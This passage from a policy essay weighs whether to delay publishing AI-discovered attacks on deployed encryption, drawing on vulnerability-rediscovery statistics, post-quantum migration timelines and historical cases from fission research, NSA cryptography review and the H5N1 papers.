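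Attackers may need time to turn a paper into a working attack. If they need A months, publication exposes defenders for only P − A months, or not at all if A is larger than P. The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November would need so much computation that A may have no practical limit, and withholding the papers would not have protected anyone.

Nobody knows R in advance either, and an average can mislead. If rediscovery is equally likely to take 1 month or 99, a nine-month repair in secret has a one-in-two chance of leaving attackers eight months to exploit the flaw, even though the average time to rediscovery is 50 months.

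Finally, the model treats a repair as a single event, but some users finish early and others never do. Repairing encryption also doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected more than 2,600 serious flaws from four software projects and counted how many a second party had reported independently. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, to 21.9% for Android. Previous estimates had been 9% or lower.

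The OpenSSL figure comes from only two duplicates among 57 records, and it leaves out Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher in its records. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That may be partly because researchers tend to search the same places at the same time, and it may also be because software makers fixed many of the flaws soon after the first report, so nobody could rediscover them later.

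Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation found a much lower rate in the same year. They studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, and that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The risk of such a disclosure in the first 90 days was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

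The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had already reported to the software's maker, many of which were probably easy to find, whereas Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that specialists thought worth keeping. The period also matters because more flaws come to light the longer one waits, according to a slide in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. Logan Brown, whose company sells secret flaws, disputed the RAND figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average life at closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years.

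At RAND's rate, outsiders would have only about a 4% chance of exposing a given flaw during nine months of secrecy. On that figure alone, delay would nearly always be right. But the figure omits flaws that spies rediscover and keep secret, unless those rediscoveries later become public.

All these numbers also predate AI models that search for flaws. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that secrecy before a patch matters much less now, because attackers can ask their own models to find the same flaw. Stenberg has received duplicate reports because several people ran the same tools on curl. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In open-source software, the fix can be one of those clues if it appears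 in the public code before users install it.

The evidence from tests of AI models is more mixed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could find flaws that AI had already discovered. They could find most of them, but not in a single run. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four runs than in one, and using several different models helped further. But the test gave each model the files that contained the flaw, which is a large hint.

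Models with less guidance overlap far less in what they find. In a test reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), the security company Echo had three leading models search the same open-source software. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. Two people who each run one search will therefore probably find different flaws. Thousands of attackers running repeated searches are much more likely to find any particular flaw, especially after a hint about where to look.

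R also depends on the type of flaw. AI mostly finds flaws that a computer can confirm automatically, such as those that crash the program. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) puts 17.3% of the flaws published between January 2024 and September 2026 in the category most exposed to AI. Weak cryptography and missing permission checks are in a harder category because a tester has to understand what the software is supposed to do. R may now be days for a simple flaw in popular open-source code but still years for a subtle flaw in an unusual product.

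### Encryption and the laboratories that follow

Attacks on encryption are much rarer, and nobody has comparable statistics for them. Outsiders took about 16 years to publish the technique that IBM and the NSA had kept secret in the 1970s. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, both within what the companies called "recent months".

That suggests that a leading laboratory can now catch up with another in months. But the companies withheld their discovery dates. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes both as discovering "the flaws", though the companies' statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. Both companies had unreleased models and expert staff, so the time between their findings is a poor guide to how long a criminal would need.

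Many attackers have to wait until somebody releases a capable model that they can download and run without its developer's safeguards. How long they wait depends on how far such models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading models.

How long defenders have also depends on when the leading laboratories release their models, because Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with unreleased ones. If a laboratory released its model four months after the discovery and downloadable models needed another six months to match it, defenders would have ten months. They could have less time if a Chinese laboratory also had a stronger unreleased model, or if someone stole the finding.

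An attacker with a comparable model would also still have to pick the right target and pay for the search. A government could afford this, since the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. R is therefore very uncertain for a finding like those in December. It could be a few months or several years, and an attacker might never find the weakness or might already know about it.

### How long it takes to replace encryption

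*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's timetable in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every key size it currently approves, meaning people may still use them but should be moving away from them. NIST will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

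Five weeks later, on December 3, NIST (2026) told organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively, starting with their most critical systems. It is also preparing a timetable earlier than those dates, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026). The table lists the main deadlines and the time from December 2026 to the end of each period named. Google's 2029 target comes from Otto.

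| Change | Planned date | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| **Chrome stops trusting one type of certificate authority key** | March 15, 2027 | About 3 |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems** | First half of 2027 | About 6 |
| **Google moves its own systems** | 2029 | About 36 |
| **US agencies' most important systems exchange keys securely** | 2030 | About 48 |
| **US agencies' most important systems use new signatures** | 2031 | About 60 |
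| **NIST disallows the old methods** | After 2035 | About 108 |

The earliest date shows what a central change can achieve. Browsers trust a website because a certificate authority has signed its certificate. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Hurst calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) that about one in four current web certificates depends on such a key. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most website owners will automatically get a suitable replacement at their next renewal.

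That repair is partial because Chrome will not reject a website for using P-256 in its own key, and a full move to post-quantum methods needs a new kind of certificate. Browser companies also cannot update military radios or hospital machines. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that operators of national security systems may have to keep equipment running for decades.

For encryption in critical systems, S is probably several years and R may well be shorter. Take S = 48 months, roughly the time until the 2030 deadline, and suppose that R = 12 and that publishing the attack would cut the repair time to P = 36. Delay and publication then both leave 36 months of exposure. Delay is still better if publication would let more attackers use the attack, but it can't keep everyone safe until the migration is finished. Its main benefit is giving owners a year to replace the systems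 where a break would do most harm.

A public warning that leaves out the method can protect defenders better than complete silence. Suppose such a warning cuts S from 48 months to 40. If R stays at 12, exposure falls from 36 months to 28. But the warning could also help attackers. If it cuts R from 12 months to 4, exposure is back to 36 months.

The December warnings contained possible clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves from the advisory's list of algorithms. Hurst was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified larger curves and long RSA keys. The day after the NSA's advice, Google acted against P-256 without giving a reason. An attacker can't be certain what these announcements mean, but now has a better idea than in November of where to spend $100,000 of computing time.

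### Which results pass the delay condition

Delay is easiest to justify when an attack targets a product that one company can repair. The company doesn't need the public's help, so secrecy barely slows the repair, and researchers can publish once the fix is in place. This applies to research on AI, such as EchoLeak, as well as research done with AI. But it justifies keeping only the particular attack secret. If the underlying technique works on every language model and nobody has a general fix, longer secrecy leaves other developers uninformed.

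Flaws in widely used open-source software warrant a short delay at most if AI can find them easily. A few days may give the maintainers time to write a patch, but a delay of several months would be hard to justify because attackers can run the same searches. Subtle flaws that no automatic test can confirm warrant a longer delay.

Delaying publication of a practical attack on deployed encryption may give owners time to protect some critical systems before others rediscover the attack, but probably not to replace everything. The delay would help most if defenders knew which systems to replace first, which is difficult while the government won't name the affected algorithms. There is no need to delay publishing an attack that nobody can carry out, like the lattice attack.

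Delaying publication usually doesn't protect people from new AI capabilities that exploit their habits, because nobody can patch a habit. It may still postpone misuse, but not always for long. Others reproduced the full GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. A delay like that protects people only if someone has a specific task to finish in that time. A laboratory with a much better voice-cloning system, for example, could warn banks privately and give them three months to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

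## What happened when other fields reviewed research before publication

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have tried to judge before publication whether a paper would help an enemy. American physicists withheld work on nuclear fission in 1940, cryptographers sent manuscripts to the NSA in the early 1980s, and a US advisory board reviewed two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012. None of these arrangements lasted long, and they ended for different reasons.

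### Fission papers in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep the details from Germany.

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard came close to persuading physicists to withhold their results in the spring of 1939. Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia University reluctantly asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers, and leading British physicists promised their support. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot thought a bomb was many years away and feared that if his team kept quiet, rivals would get the credit and the funding. The French also doubted that everyone would honour a pact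 proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and a mistaken news release had led them to think Americans were already publishing. The Columbia team then gave up and published too. In a paper on April 22, Joliot's team estimated that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. Weart credits that paper with setting off official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

For the next year, American physicists withheld only a few papers, usually because Szilard had asked them to. Szilard held back a paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work, and persuaded the graduate student Herbert Anderson to hold back his thesis. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. A senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper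 predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also split. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and agreed to delay publication.

Then, on June 15, *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley that reported the first step of Turner's process. They had been studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy.

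Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee at an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The committee members passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, to protect authors' claims to a discovery. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed about fission, and no government official took part. Weart gives no total for the papers the committee held back, but names four pieces of work that physicists withheld that year, by Szilard, Anderson, Fermi and Turner.

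The secrecy may have mattered most for carbon. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other secrets were less secure. Szilard, the French, the Germans and Soviet physicists had each worked out that a reactor was possible, and the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea as Turner within two months.

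Withholding papers also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing anything about fission, concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. By then voluntary censorship had spread well beyond uranium. TIME reported during the war that the censorship covered all US scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The army's bomb project eventually brought fission research under formal secrecy. Turner's paper did not appear until 1946.

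Szilard's idea failed in 1939 and worked in 1940, though it had hardly changed. In both years, few laboratories could do the experiments, and one editor, John Tate, handled almost every important American physics paper. The difference was the war. When Breit asked for cooperation in June 1940, German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and physicists agreed about whom they wanted to keep the work from. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

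### Cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s university researchers began inventing powerful encryption methods, in a field that had largely belonged to the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the disputes that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at a forthcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

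The government made a more direct attempt the following spring. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university had applied for a patent. The Patent Office replied with an order under the Invention Secrecy Act. If Davida disclosed the principles of the device to anyone but federal agents, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the engineers in October.

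The NSA also tried to influence research through the grant process. In 1980 it objected to proposals from Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the inventors of RSA, arguing that publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway. It asked Adleman to report any potentially classifiable findings and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, negotiated different wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

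The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected this, partly because they had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would promptly explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but the committee's conclusions would not be binding.

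Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of authors must have taken part. On these figures, the scheme took little effort and did little harm. But the NSA was dissatisfied because journals received papers at the same time as it did. It worried that a "blockbuster" containing a radical breakthrough might still be published, and it expected that danger to grow as more researchers entered the field.

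The closest thing to a major disclosure came from abroad. In 1990, Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that IBM and the NSA had kept secret since the 1970s. They were working in Israel, where a voluntary American review scheme had no influence over them.

The scheme seems to have faded during the 1980s without anyone formally ending it. Its success depended on a small group of people who knew one another. As cryptography grew, with annual conferences in America and Europe, fewer authors had a reason to ask the NSA's opinion, and computer networks made it easier to distribute a paper despite a refusal. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers after the NSA objected. Someone who had a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. In the 1990s the government relied on export licences instead,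 until the Bernstein case and a change in government policy weakened those too.

This history gives some support to critics of the NSA's 2026 plans. In 1980 the agency judged that open work by two of the inventors of RSA would harm national security, and public-key encryption went on to protect banks, shops and governments. But much of the research that worried the agency at the time helped people make codes. Publishing a new encryption method gives the public a way to protect itself, while publishing a way to break a code already in use only warns the public of the danger. The benefits of openness in the 1980s are therefore weaker evidence for publishing the attacks that AI companies withheld in December.

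### The Corson report's four criteria

Wallerstein's history was part of the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson. The US government feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American university research. The panel recommended against restricting any area of university research unless the technology met all four criteria in the table below. The right-hand column applies them to AI-backed code-breaking, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

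| Criterion (1982) | AI-backed code-breaking in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science reaches application quickly** | Development is rapid; the time to a usable attack varies from days to perhaps never |
| **It has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques** | Met; intelligence services break codes for military purposes |
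| **Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage** | Not met by the HAWK or lattice attacks; uncertain for the undisclosed weaknesses |
| **The United States is the only source, or friendly nations that could supply it have equally secure controls** | Possibly met for a few months by findings that need an unreleased American model; otherwise not met |

The fourth criterion is the hardest to satisfy. Researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in 2022, and European cryptographers can publish an attack whatever the NSA decides. Belgium and France probably don't control their mathematicians' work any more tightly than the United States does. American companies may have a temporary monopoly on findings that depend on their unreleased models. But two of these companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests the monopoly won't last long once others have comparable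 models.

The third criterion depends on whether an attack works. US agencies said in December that the undisclosed weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat, which counts against a near-term advantage. A government with enormous computing power might still gain an advantage by attacking a few valuable targets, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the method.

The four criteria would leave most university research on AI code-breaking unrestricted. They might allow a limited restriction on a practical attack that only an American laboratory could find, for as long as that remained true. Where research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would have let the government write only two conditions into its agreement with a university. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project, and it could ask for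 manuscripts when the authors submitted them to a publisher. It would have 60 days to request changes but could not order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular record of every such restriction.

Under those terms, the NSA could see university research before publication but could not veto it. But the panel was writing mainly about government-funded research at universities, which also teach and had never built controls against leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI fund their own research and already restrict access to it, so the panel's reasons for protecting universities only partly apply to them.

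A National Academies panel looked for evidence that open science was arming the Soviet Union and found little. It reported that no serious technology loss it examined was documented as resulting from open scientific communication. Soviet agents gained more from spying and buying equipment than from open research. One reason was that practical know-how mattered more than published results, and people usually had to learn it by working alongside experts. Soviet weapons designers were also slow to adopt new science.

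Both reasons are less reassuring about code-breaking now. A mathematical attack may need little more than the proof, some software and a large computer, and an intelligence service can use it without redesigning a missile. AI models can also supply some of the know-how that people once had to visit a laboratory to learn, though the 2026 trial with biology novices suggests that the models are a poor substitute when the work is hands-on.

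The Reagan administration's 1985 directive left no room for the Corson panel's middle category, but the category returned. *Security versus Openness*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 20 years later federal agencies were labelling some research "sensitive" and trying to let only US citizens have access to it. Its author had turned back several grants and contracts with these restrictions. Universities would face the same choice if the NSA required clearances for unclassified work on encryption.

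### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers.

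In December the board advised both journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that someone could use to recreate the viruses. It could only advise. The plan also had a practical flaw, because health officials and flu researchers needed those details and nobody had a secure and lawful way to share them. (The tiered access that Microsoft's researchers arranged for their DNA-screening study in 2025 is one answer to that problem.)

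At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split vote. The majority concluded that the papers gave no immediate help to an attacker, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help countries recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and that other governments would resent the United States for withholding such information. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared as dangerous as the natural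 strain and that his paper would directly help an attacker. They expected little early benefit from publication, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

All 18 voters had the same revised papers and could question the authors, but they still disagreed about the factual question of what the viruses could do. The change in the board's recommendation since December is easier to explain, because the authors had supplied new data and revised the text. If the board had insisted on the extra data at the start, it might have avoided recommending a redaction that it soon dropped.

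*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made Fouchier obtain an export licence. The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year. It had a larger effect on the experiments, because in January flu researchers began a voluntary pause on work of this kind that lasted a year. Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave any advice. The board itself said that people should identify such risks early in a project, and that a finished manuscript was far too late.

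### From reviewing papers to refusing funds

American policy followed that advice. On March 29, 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the government issued a policy that made agencies review federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. In 2014 it made universities do some of the reviewing and paused funding for certain experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through that process. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens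 of projects, many of them on tuberculosis.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the consequences could seriously harm society. When an outcome is merely possible, a new independent body must review the proposal, within 90 days if practicable, before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from those who answer no. A researcher who fails to report an unexpected danger can lose federal funding for up to five years.

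Little of this concerns published papers. Journal editors "could consider" stricter review for worrying manuscripts, but the government doesn't require it. The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents with software, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. It also doesn't cover most privately funded research, although the government plans to explore ways to include it.

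Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed rules, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the new review is ready. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date, which is closer to the government's separate 120-day deadline for listing foreign entities of concern.

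Biologists still disagree about which work is dangerous. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier US policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on what the research might lead to. A rule about consequences can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing a list, but it is harder to apply because researchers have to guess how an official will interpret it. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules. After 14 years of trying, the US government has not found a definition that specialists consider both clear and complete.

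### How the cases fare on the three conditions

| | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, 1981–82 | Bird flu, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | Physicists | The NSA, with a right of appeal | Outside experts advising the government |
| **Papers** | At least four pieces of work withheld | About 46 reviewed, two of concern | Two reviewed, both published |
| **Deployment** | Met, but of little use as a test | Partly met; governments relied on codes, businesses were starting to | Met, but of little use as a test |
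| **Identification** | Good among specialists, with one serious miss | Few objections; misses unknown | Experts split 12 to 6 |
| **Delay** | Probably useful in a race against Germany | Doubtful | Doubtful; defenders needed the data too |

The deployment condition works best when a result describes an attack on a technology that people can choose to adopt or replace. It is of little use for a bomb or a virus, because the cities and human bodies at risk already exist. With the bomb, the doubt in 1939 was whether it would ever work. Szilard had complained in 1935 that to many people it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". He was right about the danger, but the chain reactions he had in mind that year were unworkable, as his British colleagues suspected. A reviewer who restricted every subject that worried him then would have restricted a good deal of harmless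 physics.

The fission case also shows that reviewers can miss a paper even when they know what they are looking for. McMillan and Abelson, both excellent physicists, published part of the route to a bomb because they thought of it as work on new elements. Breit's committee would have caught their letter only if an editor had recognised it as relevant and sent it on. Today a mathematician might publish a result in number theory without realising that it weakens a cipher.

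In 1940, the Allies used the delay in publication to try to build an atomic bomb first, because cities had no defense against one. Flu researchers wanted time to develop vaccines and watch for dangerous strains, but keeping the mutations secret could have slowed that work. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a way to make a virus helps defenders less when the virus is hard to vaccinate against, and may help them more when people can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Encryption falls between these cases, since replacements exist but take years to install.

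### What carries over to AI

The voluntary cryptography scheme is the closest precedent for the NSA's reported first look, but it suited an unusual field. Wallerstein said it was workable because there were only a few dozen researchers, the agency understood the subject, and very few papers posed a problem. The Corson panel concluded that other fields probably couldn't copy it. AI research as a whole can't, because a single conference received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and no agency understands all of them.

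Code-breaking with unreleased AI models is a much better match for the 1982 scheme. Only a handful of companies can do it, the NSA has the expertise, and serious findings are still rare. Voluntary review might work about as well in that narrow area as it did in 1982. It would stop working as capable models spread, just as the earlier scheme did when cryptography grew. Any agreement that depends on there being so few laboratories therefore needs a set date for reconsidering it.

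Private ownership makes secrecy easier to impose but harder for outsiders to trust. Breit had to persuade independent professors and editors, while an AI company can tell its employees not to publish and stop its customers from using a model for the work. According to Grubbs, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4 that the NSA had asked the laboratories to confine further cryptographic work to small teams cooperating with the agency. In 1940, a similar restriction would have required negotiating with physicists all over the country. But the physicists had nothing to sell, and their colleagues could see that the secrecy was for the war. Companies have products and rivals, so outsiders have more reason to ask whether a delay serves the company's own interests.

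Private ownership also weakens the control over funding that biology came to rely on. The US government can refuse to fund a dangerous experiment at a university, but that threat means little to a company that pays for its own research. The nearest equivalent would be a check inside the company before it commits computing power to attacking a widely used cipher. Staff could decide then who would see a successful attack and whom to warn. This check would miss some discoveries, because Anthropic and OpenAI came across the weaknesses in deployed encryption while testing new models.

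Review in other fields has been slow compared with the pace of AI research. The bird flu board needed about half a year to reach its final advice, the Corson panel allowed 60 days, and the new biology body has 90 days. Claude Mythos found its attack on HAWK in 60 hours. Reviewers don't have to work as fast as the model, since a finding can be kept confidential until they finish. But another laboratory may find the same thing during a long review, and one author may soon produce more papers than a committee can read by mail. Many AI researchers also post papers online before any journal sees them, so no editor is in a position to intercept a dangerous one, as John Tate was.

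Some details of these earlier schemes would be useful for AI. Breit's promise to publish withheld papers with their original dates removed one reason for refusing to cooperate, and an AI laboratory could make the same promise to its staff. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had more to lose than famous ones. The audits in the 2026 biology policy could help AI conferences, which otherwise have to trust authors who declare that their work raises no security issues. If the government published the kind of record that the Corson panel wanted it to keep, outsiders could see whether a review meant for rare cases was becoming routine.

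Joliot's refusal shows how voluntary pacts between laboratories can fail. The French had decent reasons for publishing, and once they did, the Columbia physicists saw no point in staying silent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could similarly agree not to publish attacks on encryption, but the agreement would last only until a capable laboratory outside it, perhaps in China or Europe, decided to publish. The 1940 agreement succeeded because the physicists whose cooperation mattered shared an enemy. Cryptographers today work in rival countries, and many regard the NSA as an adversary that encryption should withstand.
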